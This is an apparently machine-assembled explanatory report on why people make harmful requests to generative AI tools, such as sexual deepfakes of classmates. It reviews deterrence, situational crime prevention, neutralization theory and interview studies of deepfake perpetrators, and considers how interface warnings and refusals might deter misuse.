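# How users rationalize harmful AI requests and what interface design can do about it

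## Harmful requests, deterrence and the places an interface can act

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request, or prompt. A harmful request is one for content or help that would injure someone or break the law or the provider's rules. Examples range from scam messages to sexual pictures of people who never agreed to them. Many people who make harmful requests know which rule they are breaking and already have a reason why it should not apply this time. Criminologists have studied such reasons since the 1950s. Designers of websites and apps can add a warning, add a delay or reword a refusal, and the practical question is whether any of these changes what people do.

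Making a harmful request seldom takes skill. *Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse From Real World Data* (Iyer, 2024) summarizes a Google team's study of 191 media reports of generative AI misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. In about nine out of ten cases, people exploited the tools' ordinary capabilities without attacking their defences. The most common aim was to sway public opinion (27% of cases), and scams made up another 18%. Press reports are a poor sample of what people type in private, so these shares are weak evidence of how common each kind of request is.

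Some people make harmful requests publicly, on mainstream products. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) analyzed 50,000 posts on the social network X that asked its chatbot, Grok, for images around New Year 2026, and 20,000 images that Grok produced. Of those images, 53% showed people in minimal attire, most of them women, though not every such image was necessarily abusive. The report also found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else's post.

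### Three kinds of user

Suppose a student asks an image generator to make a nude version of a classmate's photo. Three kinds of people could make that request. A curious or careless student wants to see what the tool will do and has hardly thought about the classmate. Another student knows this is wrong, and would say so if a friend did it, but excuses it as a joke that nobody will see. A determined offender has already decided to humiliate or blackmail the classmate and is looking for a tool that works.

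The student's excuse is what criminologists call a technique of neutralization, which lets people break a rule they otherwise accept without feeling like wrongdoers.

Criminologists have described similar types. In *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, Cornish and Clarke (2003) described an "anti-social predator", mostly free of moral scruples, who chooses a setting for the opportunities it offers. Their "mundane offender" is an ordinary person with a conscience and a stake in society who fiddles expenses or drives home drunk, and who feels a need to make excuses. They called this group "ambivalently criminal people committing ambiguously criminal acts". Their remaining type, the "provoked offender", reacts to pressure or frustration in the setting. The careless user has no exact counterpart in their scheme. The closest is the beginner, whose readiness to offend is still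 tentative.

These are ideal types, and the same person can fit different types on different days. The distinction matters because no single measure will reach all of them. Cornish and Clarke expected appeals to conscience to work mainly on mundane offenders and beginners and to have little effect on predators. They added that predators also commit minor offences, perhaps more often and with worse results, so a warning that reaches only people with scruples may prevent less harm than the number of people it stops would suggest.

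The mundane offender may not fully describe the student, because most of Cornish and Clarke's examples are petty and a sexual image of a real person is not. However, they also listed sexual harassment, reasoning that a significant minority of people, usually men, still dispute that it is a crime. On their account, an offence is easy to excuse when people can tell themselves it hardly counts. Researchers would need to ask users whether they see AI images that way.

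### Deterrence

The oldest idea about how to stop these people is deterrence, which means preventing an act through the expectation of a penalty. Since Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, deterrence theorists have worked with three quantities. Certainty is the probability that someone who commits the act will be penalized, severity is how unpleasant the penalty is, and swiftness (also called immediacy or celerity) is how soon the penalty follows the act.

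Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concluded that certainty matters more than severity, and then narrowed the claim. Certainty of punishment is a product of several probabilities:

P(penalty) = P(caught) × P(prosecuted, if caught) × P(convicted, if prosecuted) × P(penalty, if convicted)

Almost all the supporting evidence concerns the chance of being caught. When German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery, which visible police deter, rose sharply, while fraud changed less. In a randomized experiment on crime hot spots, doubling patrols cut crime calls by 6% to 13%. The evidence that harsher penalties deter crime is weaker. Offending in Florida barely dips at 18, when young people move to the much tougher adult courts. California's "three strikes" law did reduce arrests by about 20% among people with two strikes, but those it failed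 to deter faced sentences of 25 years or more.

Part of Nagin's explanation is that a person can lose the respect of family and friends, and their standing at work, just by being arrested, whatever the court does later. A longer sentence adds little to these informal consequences. Another part is that adding years to an already long sentence deters few more people. A certain punishment still has to be unpleasant to deter. When courts made a short jail term a near-certain result of not paying a fine, people paid. Researchers have studied the swiftness of punishment much less, partly because it is hard to measure.

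If the provider of an image generator detects half of all forbidden requests and suspends the account in one in ten of those cases, the chance of suspension per request is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. Doubling the length of the suspension doesn't change that chance. Based on Nagin's findings, the provider would do better to raise the chance of detection, or at least users' estimate of it, because people respond to the risk they perceive. For example, a student who believes that nobody looks at prompts sees no risk in sending a forbidden one.

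Nagin also distinguished between police as apprehension agents, who arrest people after a crime, and as sentinels, whose presence prevents it. He thought the sentinel role was the main source of deterrence from policing. Banning a user is like an apprehension, and a visible notice beside the prompt box is closer to a sentinel. A provider's count of banned accounts therefore doesn't measure how many requests a notice prevented, just as arrest figures leave out robberies that nobody attempted.

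In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2024) agreed that perceived certainty is the most important factor in deterrence, but reported that researchers regard deterrence as a costly way to get minor gains in compliance, and that other approaches do as well or better for less money. This research is about law and policing, so applying its conclusions to chatbots is an inference, though a reasonable one to test.

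### Situational crime prevention

One alternative is to change the setting rather than the penalty. Situational crime prevention, which Ronald Clarke developed, alters the place where an act happens so that the act takes more effort, carries more risk or is harder to excuse. Clarke's 1997 list had 16 techniques. Cornish and Clarke extended it to 25, partly in reply to the psychologist Richard Wortley, who had argued that settings can supply the motive for a crime as well as the opportunity. *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* arranges them in a grid under five strategies. The everyday examples below come from that grid, and the AI counterparts are illustrations.

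| Strategy | Everyday examples | Possible counterpart in an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering locks, entry phones | An identity check before image editing |
| Increase the risks | Red light cameras, taxi driver IDs | A notice that staff may review requests |
| Reduce the rewards | Ink tags on merchandise | No sharing of a flagged result |
| Reduce provocations | Efficient queues, polite service | A refusal that does not insult the user |
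| Remove excuses | "Shoplifting is stealing", litter bins | The rule on consent, shown before the upload |

"Remove excuses" is the strategy that directly addresses neutralization. It covers setting rules, posting instructions, alerting conscience, making it easy to comply, and controlling drugs and alcohol. The reasoning is that a mundane offender isn't fully committed until the act itself, so a reminder at that moment can still dissuade them. Someone who has just read that the kind of picture they are requesting harms the person in it will find it harder to claim they didn't know.

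Cornish and Clarke were less sure how such reminders work. A sign can appeal to conscience and also suggest that somebody is watching, and it is hard to tell which had the effect. Similarly, if the student closes the chatbot window after reading a reminder, the reason may be guilt or fear of a ban. Cornish and Clarke also warned that signs can backfire, since "shoplifting is stealing" may bring shoplifting to mind, and petty or unenforceable rules can provoke even people who mostly behave.

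### Five points in one request

An AI product can act on the student's request at five points.

The earliest place an interface can act is sign-up. A provider can ask for a name, an age or a payment card before it opens a feature, which adds effort and reduces anonymity. In January 2026, after the outcry over sexualized images, Grok limited image generation to paying subscribers. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics called the step "insulting" and "not effective". Users also formally accept the rules at sign-up, though few probably understand them clearly. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the policies of 14 consumer tools. The University of Chicago, where the researchers work, described the guidance as often buried in a maze of terms, FAQs and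 support pages.

A product can next show a standing notice at the prompt box, where the student uploads the photo and types. The familiar notice that AI can make mistakes is about the system's errors, not misuse by the user. It does poorly even for that purpose. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), users consistently rated vague phrases of this type lower than specific advice such as "double-check for accuracy".

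When this student sends the prompt, software can check it and hold it back. This is the first point where the product can respond to what the student wants, and the last before any image exists. It could ask whether the person in the photo has agreed, or block the request.

The fourth place an interface can act is the reply, where the model can refuse, explain, offer something harmless or suggest where to find help. In more than a thousand Reddit posts that Gao and colleagues collected, people complained that explanations were generic and that identical requests got different responses. People who post about moderation are more likely than most to have a grievance, but such inconsistency matters for deterrence because a student who gets a refusal may reasonably conclude that trying again is worthwhile.

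After the reply, the provider can still stop the student from sharing the conversation, send a warning, suspend or close the account, or tell the police. None of these steps deletes an image the student has already saved.

### What products show now

*Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* (Luera, Rossi and colleagues, 2024), which covers more than a hundred articles, reports "little to no warning" that a query could lead to misuse. It is easy to read too much into this remark, because it is a single sentence without a count, in a passage on open problems, and many of the systems were research prototypes for drawing, music or writing. The survey also covers only interactions that the user starts deliberately, and a warning triggered by software doesn't fit neatly within that scope.

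OpenAI's image generator DALL·E already issued warnings by August 2022. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), a hostile critique of OpenAI's moderation of DALL·E, draws on user discussions from that month. According to the paper, users who collected tens of warnings in as many minutes seemed sure to lose their accounts.

The large providers now describe graded responses to misuse. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user that content may violate its policies or blocks the model from responding. Its current help page on account actions lists warnings, temporary suspensions, permanent closures and appeals. OpenAI has separate warnings and suspensions for child safety, which would apply to the student if the classmate is under 18. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI also closes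 a banned user's other accounts and takes steps to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says the company warns users of its chatbot, Claude, when it believes their prompts violate its policy. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, including attempts to make intimate images without consent.

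In 2026, major products do have misuse warnings, but most of what the companies describe happens after they detect misuse. A user who has not yet sent anything may see no rules at all. The companies also don't report on their pages how often warnings appear, what they look like or whether users behave differently afterwards.

### How researchers test whether any of it works

An attitude survey would ask students whether making such an image is wrong and how likely they think they are to be caught. Their answers would show what they believe, which can differ from what they do. In one American study that Nagin reviewed, young men's estimates of their chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they became legal adults, but the offences they reported did not convincingly change.

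In an imagined-scenario study, participants read about a student with a photo and an image generator, then say what they would do in that position. Researchers can show a warning to a random half of them to test whether it changes stated intentions. However, participants can say "I would stop" without having to do it, and people tend to give answers that make them look decent.

To observe real behavior, researchers can run a honeypot experiment, which offers unsuspecting people a fake opportunity for wrongdoing and records whether they take it. A team might advertise a fictitious "undressing" tool and count how many visitors press the button to use it. The visitors aren't adjusting their behavior for an interviewer. However, the team usually knows little about them, can't follow them after they leave, and has deceived them.

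A randomized trial assigns people by chance to see a measure or not. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, so any later difference in behavior comes from the measure. Honeypot studies often use random assignment too, and those that do provide some of the clearest evidence on warnings. A trial only measures the effect for the people and product it tested, so a result from visitors to a pornography site may not hold for students using a chatbot.

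When a company changes a product for everyone at once, researchers can't run a randomized experiment on the change. They can instead compare outcomes before and after it with outcomes over the same period in a similar group that it didn't affect. Researchers used this method to study tougher federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia. They compared the city's gun homicides with those of cities whose earlier trends had been similar, and found no apparent deterrent effect. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the change. That is a strong assumption for AI products, because their makers may replace the model, the filter and the warning text in the same week.

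## Techniques of neutralization and whether excuses cause the act

If an interface shows users the rule on consent before they upload, it takes away an excuse. This prevents harm only if the excuse helped cause the request. Two American sociologists proposed in 1957 that excuses help cause offences, and criminologists still disagree about whether they were right.

### The 1957 theory

In the 1950s, an influential explanation of juvenile crime was that delinquents have values of their own. Albert Cohen's *Delinquent Boys* (1955) described a subculture that inverts middle-class values, so that a boy who steals is doing right by his gang's standards. Gresham Sykes and David Matza doubted this in *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957). If delinquents thought stealing was right, they would be indignant when punished, as conscientious objectors are, but many seem ashamed. They often admire honest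 people. They are selective about victims and follow maxims such as "don't steal from friends", which would be odd if they considered stealing a virtue. They also depend on adults who disapprove of crime, sometimes including parents who commit crimes themselves. Sykes and Matza admitted that much of the evidence on guilt came from the impressions of people who worked with young offenders.

This left them to explain why people break laws they believe in. They start from the fact that rules have exceptions. Most people think killing is wrong but also think a soldier may kill an enemy in combat. Criminal law makes exceptions too, including self-defence, insanity and necessity. In this account, delinquents add exceptions that the courts and most other people would reject. A boy who believes that one of these exceptions covers him can steal while still believing that stealing is wrong, and without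 thinking much worse of himself.

Sykes and Matza thought people come up with such justifications before an act as well as after it, and that having them beforehand makes the act possible. Other writers had usually treated justifications as a way to fend off blame afterwards. Sykes and Matza called justifications used beforehand techniques of neutralization and described five. The table below gives the slogan for each from their paper. The last column illustrates each one with an employee, one of Cornish and Clarke's mundane offenders, who is about to claim a family dinner as a business expense.

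| Technique | Slogan | What the employee might think |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "I didn't mean it" | "My first manager taught me to fill in the form this way" |
| Denial of injury | "I didn't really hurt anybody" | "A company this size won't miss the price of a dinner" |
| Denial of the victim | "They had it coming to them" | "They haven't paid me for overtime in years" |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "Everybody's picking on me" | "The directors claim for far worse" |
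| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I didn't do it for myself" | "It was my mother's birthday, and family comes first" |

Delinquents who deny responsibility may call the act an accident, but they may also blame unloving parents, bad company or a slum neighborhood. Sykes and Matza noticed how much this sounds like sociology. The theory doesn't depend on whether an excuse is true. The employee may really have worked unpaid overtime, and thinking about it still deflects blame. An excuse also doesn't have to be a worked-out argument. Denial of injury, in particular, is often just a hazy feeling that the act will do no great harm.

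Sykes and Matza also used "denial of the victim" for cases that hardly involve an excuse. When the victim is absent, unknown or an abstraction, as in many property crimes, the offender may be only dimly aware that a victim exists. The rule against hurting people may then never come to mind. This fits the careless student with the image generator, who sees only a photo and a text box. A reminder would give that student a thought they were missing rather than rebut an excuse.

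Sykes and Matza were more tentative than their paper's reputation suggests. They divided the techniques into five types for convenience, and wanted research on which people use which technique for which offence. They accepted that an excuse may not fully protect someone from guilt, and that some delinquents may be so cut off from conventional society that they don't need one.

### Later techniques

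Other researchers soon found excuses that didn't fit the five types well. In the defence of necessity, a person claims to have had no acceptable alternative. The employee might say they couldn't have paid the rent otherwise. Carl Klockars described the metaphor of the ledger in 1974, in a study of a professional dealer in stolen goods. A person using this excuse counts good deeds as credit against bad ones, so the employee who has trained three new colleagues this year feels owed a dinner. In postponement, the employee promises to stop after this month or to make up for it later.

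The list of neutralization techniques had grown so long that Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018) worried researchers were picking from it arbitrarily. In *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, they collected 1,251 different examples from academic and professional writing and sorted them into four categories, 12 techniques and 60 subtechniques.

| Category | Techniques | An example from the collection |
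|---|---|---|
| Distorting the facts | Casting doubt on facts, denying them, inventing new ones | Smokers who said the link with cancer was unproven |
| Negating the norm | Treating the norm as irrelevant, appealing to another norm, calling the breach minor | "It is just for one time" |
| Blaming the circumstances | Pointing to limited options, a limited role or limited choice | "I felt pressured by the boss" |
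| Hiding behind oneself | Pleading imperfect knowledge, abilities or intentions | "I'm just a kleptomaniac" |

The categories are ordered by how much room a person has left before they must admit guilt. If the employee says a client came to the dinner and an auditor shows that this is false, the employee can still say that everyone claims such dinners, then that a manager encouraged it, and finally that they have always been hopeless with money. The reverse is harder, because someone who begins with "my manager made me do it" has already conceded that the claim was wrong. Necessity therefore comes fairly late, under circumstances. The ledger and postponement come earlier, under the norm, and postponement is the weaker of the two because the person offers only words as compensation.

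Kaptein and van Helvoort expect people to start near the top of the list when they can, but they left that for others to test. To check the sorting, they had nine academics and practitioners categorize 30 randomly chosen examples. Their choices matched the model's technique in 93% of cases and its subtechnique in 85%. This suggests that people can use the categories consistently, though it doesn't show that offenders move through them in order.

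The last items on the list are also hard to count as excuses. They include a street robber who robbed people because "it's fun to me" and others who said they had no conscience. Those remarks describe what the offenders enjoy or what they are like, and it is hard to see what guilt they relieve. If every remark an offender makes about a crime counts as a neutralization, every offender would have one and no evidence could count against the theory.

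### Moral disengagement, motives and pretexts

In a parallel theory from psychology, Albert Bandura argued that people hold back from wrongdoing partly because they expect to blame themselves for it. He called the processes that switch off this self-blame moral disengagement. *Moral Disengagement as a Self-Regulatory Cognitive Process of Transgressions* (Concha-Salgado, Ramírez and colleagues, 2022) lists his eight mechanisms in four groups. People can redescribe the act by giving it a moral purpose, a harmless name or a flattering comparison with something worse. They can pass responsibility to someone else or spread it across a group. They can ignore or play down the consequences. They can also see the victims as less than human or blame them for what happened.

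Much of Bandura's list matches Sykes and Matza's five techniques. Playing down consequences is denial of injury, and blaming the victim is denial of the victim. But condemning the condemners has no obvious place in Bandura's list, and Sykes and Matza had no separate category for euphemism, even though "borrowing" a car was one of their examples.

A more important difference is how researchers measure the two. Bandura's questionnaire consists of 32 general statements, such as "It is alright to fight to protect your friends". Most studies of the questionnaire have found that answers reflect one overall tendency instead of eight separate ones, and Concha-Salgado and colleagues found the same with a ten-item version among 528 Chilean adolescents. A high score therefore suggests that a person accepts excuses readily, but it gives little indication of which excuse that person would use when asking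 an image generator for a nude picture of a classmate.

A motive is a reason for wanting to do something, while a neutralization is a way of setting aside a reason not to do it. The student may want the picture out of sexual interest or to impress friends. Neither motive explains how the student gets past the thought that making it is wrong, but "it's only a joke" might. Revenge can serve as both motive and neutralization, since "she humiliated me" gives the student a reason to act and also lets the student see the classmate as deserving it.

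A pretext is a reason the user gives the model to get its help, such as a claim to have permission or a professional need, and the user doesn't have to believe it. A neutralization has to persuade the user at least a little, and the user may never mention it to the model. The student could lie and tell the image generator that the classmate has agreed, while privately thinking that a picture nobody else sees can't hurt anyone. A blackmailer could tell the same lie without having any private excuse.

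This distinction affects what researchers can learn from chat logs. Logs record what people told the model, so counting the justifications in them mixes pretexts with true explanations and can't show how many users believed their own excuses. Interviews have a similar weakness, since an offender may offer an excuse to look better to the interviewer.

A provider that checks a claim of permission and finds it false can block the request, but the student still believes that a private picture is harmless and may look for another tool. People can also deceive themselves by rehearsing a lie until they believe it, according to the psychologist William von Hippel and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, whom Kaptein and van Helvoort cite. Someone who types the same pretext every day might come to believe it, though this is speculation.

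### The argument behind removing excuses

An interface can prevent harm by attacking excuses if four things are true:

1. The user accepts the rule.
2. Breaking the rule would make the user feel guilty, and the prospect of guilt is a restraint.
3. The user has the excuse before acting, and the excuse weakens that restraint.
4. Taking the excuse away restores the restraint, so some users don't act.

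Sykes and Matza argued for the first three claims. Situational crime prevention adds the last, a practical step that could fail even if all the earlier claims are true.

### Do offenders accept the rule and feel guilty?

Agnew (1994), in *Techniques of Neutralization and Violence*, used data from the National Youth Survey, which followed a national sample of American adolescents who were 11 to 17 when first interviewed. Few generally approved of violence or were indifferent to it, but a large percentage accepted justifications for it in particular situations. This fits Sykes and Matza's view that people can accept a rule and still make exceptions to it.

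Such a survey mostly reaches ordinary teenagers. For *When Being Good Is Bad*, Topalli (2005) interviewed active drug dealers, street robbers and carjackers recruited on the streets of St. Louis. They cared a great deal about their self-image, but they judged themselves by the "code of the streets". Under that code, they had to explain holding down a legitimate job or being a good husband. Topalli concluded that they still used neutralization, but to excuse good behavior. If he is right, they felt no guilt about robbery that an excuse could remove.

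According to *Neutralization Without Drift*, which draws on later interviews with carjackers, serious offenders who are committed to crime do neutralize their bad conduct. "Drift" is Matza's word for moving back and forth between conventional and criminal life, and these carjackers made excuses without meaningfully drifting. The two sets of interviews may have involved different kinds of offenders, or the researchers may have interpreted similar remarks differently. For example, an offender who says a victim was careless with his car could be easing his conscience or just describing an easy target.

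Topalli's interviewees were all African-American and came from extremely poor, violent neighborhoods, so the finding may not apply to people who misuse a chatbot, though the general point does. Someone who belongs to an online group that admires fake nude images may be living by that group's code, and reminding them of the ordinary rule would have little effect. The argument for removing excuses is stronger for the student who would object if a friend made the picture.

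Guilt is also poor evidence for the theory because a defender can take its presence as a sign that the offender accepts the rule and its absence as a sign that the excuse worked. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers have to measure disapproval of the act separately from acceptance of excuses, then test whether excuses matter more to people who disapprove. Agnew did this and found that excuses were most likely to lead to violence among adolescents who disapproved of violence and had delinquent friends. This is some of the best support for the theory, because people who see nothing wrong with hitting someone shouldn't need an excuse for it.

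### Does the excuse come first?

Travis Hirschi, whose *Causes of Delinquency* (1969) became a founding text of control theory, thought the delinquent act more likely comes before the excuse. On the simplest reading of this view, excuses are a by-product of the act. For example, a student makes a harmful picture on impulse, feels bad and then decides it was a joke. Removing the excuse would make the student feel worse but would not have prevented the picture.

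Maruna and Copes (2005), in *What Have We Learned From Five Decades of Neutralization Research?*, raised the same objection, asking how anyone can neutralize something they haven't done yet. Taken literally, the objection is too broad, because people can feel uneasy about a plan, and an employee filling in a false expense claim has plenty of time to think of a reason. But it is a fair objection to the idea that excuses explain a first offence, which often involves little planning.

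When someone repeats an offence, an excuse they invented after the first time is available before the next, so neutralization can both follow and precede offending. Hirschi allowed for this, and W. William Minor developed the idea in a 1984 article that called neutralization a "hardening process". In this process, a person excuses breaking a rule and then breaks it more easily the next time.

To separate cause from effect, researchers question the same people at least twice. In its simplest form, the analysis estimates two equations:

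offending at time 2 = a × excuses at time 1 + b × offending at time 1

excuses at time 2 = c × offending at time 1 + d × excuses at time 1

If *a* is large and *c* is close to zero, excuses seem to come first. If *c* is large and *a* is close to zero, the act seems to come first, as Hirschi argued. If both are sizeable, excuses and acts reinforce each other, as in hardening.

Minor (1981), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, questioned 478 students twice about which excuses they accepted and whether they had taken part in minor forms of deviance, including marijuana use, fighting and being drunk and disorderly. For the most part, accepting excuses predicted later behavior. He had expected the theory to apply best to people who mostly conform, but excuses predicted the behavior better among students who had already engaged in it. This result fits poorly with a theory of first offences and is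 roughly what one would expect from hardening.

Agnew compared the second and third waves of the National Youth Survey, which were a year apart and had 1,655 and 1,626 respondents. Adolescents who accepted more justifications for violence went on to commit more of it. The sample was nationally representative and much larger than Minor's, and few respondents dropped out between waves. However, the four questions on excuses were mainly about denial of the victim, so the result is weak evidence about the other techniques. Violence between teenagers also tends to involve a known opponent and some provocation, unlike most requests to an image generator.

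Two later studies came to opposite conclusions about which effect is larger. *Exploring the Temporal Dynamics of the Neutralization/Delinquency Relationship* (Morris and Copes, 2012) analyzed one age group from the Denver Youth Survey and found that excuses predicted delinquency more robustly than delinquency predicted excuses. *Rationalizing Delinquency* (Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues, 2014) followed 626 young people in New Hampshire and found that behavior changed attitudes much more than attitudes changed behavior. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Morris and Copes asked about excuses for particular kinds of delinquency, and many of the effects they found varied by kind. Rebellon and colleagues studied attitudes toward delinquency, a broader category that makes it easy to confuse approving of an act with excusing it.

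Topalli, Higgins and Copes (2014) reported in *Causal Model of Neutralization Acceptance and Delinquency* that excuses had a causal effect on delinquency among participants in a study of a gang-resistance programme. They also found that the participants fell into four groups whose readiness to use excuses stayed stable between the ages of 12 and 16, and that the groups that used more excuses also offended more. This readiness looks more like a lasting difference between people than a thought that occurs at the moment of temptation. A sentence on a screen is unlikely to change such a disposition, though it might make one particular excuse harder to use.

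None of these studies assigned excuses at random, so something else, such as growing up, could be driving both the excuses and the offences. *It's Okay, Everyone Else Is Doing It* (Decrop and McCart, 2026) tracked 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix through 11 interviews over seven years. Moral disengagement and the number of delinquent friends fell together over the long run, but an unusually high level of one at one interview did little to predict the other at the next. Most of these short-term effects were not statistically significant, and the few that were had standardized sizes between −0.13 and 0.08, with some in the unexpected direction. The outcome was friends' offending rather than the participants' own, so this is only indirect evidence about excuses. It does show that two things can decline together for years with little evidence that either causes the other.

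Timing is also a difficulty, because Sykes and Matza's claim is about what a person thinks shortly before an act, whereas Agnew's interviews were a year apart. Surveys of this kind can show that people who generally accept excuses later offend more, but not that anyone used an excuse on the day of an offense.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have measured how strongly moral disengagement correlates with harmful behavior, but they don't establish which comes first. Concha-Salgado and colleagues summarize several. One covering 20 articles on crime found an average correlation of 0.35, another of 41 papers on aggression found the same figure, and a third of 27 studies of children and adolescents found 0.25 for bullying and 0.31 for cyberbullying. A correlation of 0.35 means that differences in moral disengagement account for about 12% (0.35²) of the differences in offending.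 That is a respectable figure in psychology, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained and is equally compatible with Hirschi's order.

Maruna and Copes concluded from five decades of research that the theory had received only mixed support, partly because criminologists had treated it as an explanation of why people start offending. They thought it made more sense as an explanation of why people continue or stop. The handbook chapter *Neutralization* (2021) still lists whether excuses precede deviant behavior as an open issue, although it says excuses play an important role in the decision to offend.

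For AI products, the hardening account seems the most plausible reading of this evidence, and it implies that a first request and a twentieth need different treatment. A student trying an "undressing" feature for the first time may not have an excuse yet, and a clear statement of the harm could make it harder to invent one. By the twentieth picture, the student has had plenty of practice at excusing the act.

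### Does removing the excuse prevent the act?

Even if excuses come before the act, removing one may not help, because people can replace it with another. For example, 100 users might be about to request a sexual image of a real person, with 40 of them relying on the thought that nobody will be hurt. If a message convinces all 40 that the person would be hurt, but 30 of them then decide that the person deserves it or that everyone else is doing it, the message prevents at most ten requests. Kaptein and van Helvoort's ordering suggests that switching should be easiest for excuses about facts, since so many others remain available.

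The best way to test whether excuses cause the act is to change the excuse and watch the behavior. Kaptein and van Helvoort describe laboratory experiments by von Hippel, Lakin and Shakarchi in which people were more likely to cheat when they could pass it off as unintentional than when it was clearly deliberate. Because the experimenters controlled whether the excuse was available, the result is better evidence of causation than any of the surveys. However, the cheating was minor and happened in a laboratory. The experimenters also removed the excuse by changing the situation, whereas a product that only tells users their excuse is bad leaves them free to disagree.

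Programmes for young offenders try to change moral thinking more thoroughly than a website could. Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues (2023) pooled 11 studies of programmes that target moral judgment and found that it improved by an average of 0.39 standard deviations, a small-to-medium effect. So people can learn to reason better about right and wrong, at least with sustained help. But someone can reason well about a dilemma in a classroom and still find an excuse for treating their own case differently.

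Maruna and Copes also rejected the assumption that every excuse is bad and that people reform by accepting complete responsibility. The excuse "I was drunk and showing off" lets someone believe they are decent and can behave better. Someone who instead concludes "I'm the kind of person who does this" has no excuse and perhaps less reason to stop. Telling the student in a message that making the picture harms the classmate removes an excuse without judging the student's character. Calling the student an abuser may remove both the excuse and the wish to behave better.

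## What people who misuse generative AI say in their own defence

Agnew and Topalli studied violence and robbery. Other researchers have since asked similar questions of people who misused generative AI, including people who made sexual images of others and students who cheated on coursework. These users gave most of Sykes and Matza's five excuses and a few that depend on the technology.

### Ten people who made sexual deepfakes

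Some of the most detailed accounts come from *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, an Australian study by Flynn, Powell and colleagues, who interviewed ten perpetrators and 15 victims in June 2024. Sexualized deepfake abuse means making, sharing or threatening to make or share an altered nude or sexual image of a real person without consent. A recruitment company invited people on its database who had agreed to hear about research. Nobody knows how many invitations it sent, but 33 people said they qualified and 25 took part, for a small payment. The interviews took place over audio-only Zoom calls and lasted 48 minutes on average. Where possible, participants spoke to an interviewer of their own gender, because male perpetrators in the team's earlier research had told male interviewers more.

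Eight of the ten perpetrators were men. They were between 22 and 53 years old, with an average age of nearly 37. The group therefore leaves out the school pupils who, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), have used "nudify" apps to make sexual images of their mostly female classmates. All ten had made and shared images, and seven had also committed similar abuse with real intimate pictures. None had faced legal penalties.

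People who agree to discuss such behavior are probably those who find it easiest to justify. Four victims described threats to publish fake images of them unless they paid, but none of the perpetrators interviewed gave money as a motive, so blackmailers seem not to have taken part. The interviewers also asked whether participants had thought at the time that their behavior might be harmful, which practically invites a justification. For these reasons, and because Flynn and colleagues don't count how many people gave each excuse, the interviews are good evidence of what the excuses sound like but poor evidence of how common they are.

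### Denial of injury

Perpetrators often denied hurting anyone but accepted that such images could do harm in other cases. One participant, whom the researchers call Malik, could see that a fake might compromise some people, but said of this one, "it was fine. It was quite funny". Idris thought images were harmful if somebody made them maliciously, made them look real and spread them to damage a reputation, and harmless when "clearly done as a joke". His own images were of a male friend whom others had been teasing for "acting a bit gay".

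Idris fits Sykes and Matza's description well, because he accepts that sexual fakes can be wrong but allows an exception that covers him. But he judges a fake only by what its maker intended and whether it fools anyone. The joke depended on humiliating the friend, which a picture can do even when everyone knows it is fake.

Victims sometimes said similar things. Emilia, whose altered picture circulated among people she knew, called it "a very stupid joke that went too far". Flynn and colleagues suggest that playing down the harm helped victims cope. The same words can therefore ease a perpetrator's guilt or a victim's distress, and a researcher can't always tell which from the words alone.

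In *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, a much larger survey of adults in Australia, the UK and the US, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2026) also found people who said they were joking. According to a research review by Döring and Le (2026), 3.2% of respondents had made, shared or threatened to share AI-generated sexual images of someone without consent, and 18% had viewed such images. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports that those who shared images most often said they did it "for fun/as a joke", while those who made them most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or were showing off.

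The answer "For fun/as a joke" combines a motive with an excuse. It doesn't separate people who shared a picture for amusement from those who, by calling it a joke, may also be claiming that it did no real harm. The percentages also describe fairly few people. The rates were 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US, or roughly 290 people in total if each country had about 2,400 respondents. (These rates fit the overall 3.2% only if the researchers weighted the countries by population.) The makers and the sharers are each smaller groups.

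Many respondents admitted to worse motives. According to Hedrih, 26% of sharers and 22% of makers said they wanted to destroy the person's reputation, and 20% of sharers and 12% of makers said they did it for financial gain. They may also have had excuses, but a survey question about motives wouldn't reveal how they justified their actions to themselves.

A related excuse is that the picture isn't real. Flynn and colleagues note that, before new legislation in 2023, the law on intimate images in England and Wales excluded deepfakes on the grounds that fakes supposedly did less harm. Ordinary people seem less willing to accept this excuse, at least when they imagine being the target. Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 Americans to imagine that a partner or a stranger had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. Respondents strongly opposed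 making such videos, especially sexual ones, and opposed sharing them even more. The paper also cites research by Kugler and Pace, in which labelling a video as fake made non-sexual deepfakes seem less harmful, but not sexual ones.

Some people say that a picture nobody else sees can't hurt anyone. For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who use AI to make sexual content, much of which doesn't show real people. One participant defended a friend who made anime-style sexual pictures of people he knew. The participant said more lifelike ones "could be a little creepy", but reasoned that what people look at in private doesn't affect others. According to Mink and colleagues, nearly half of the Americans in Brigham's survey believed the same.

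A student who wants a nude picture of a classmate makes the same excuse when he tells himself that nobody will see it. All ten of the Australian perpetrators later shared what they made. A sample of ten volunteers can't show how often that happens, but their accounts are a reason to doubt that pictures made for private use stay private.

### Denial of the victim

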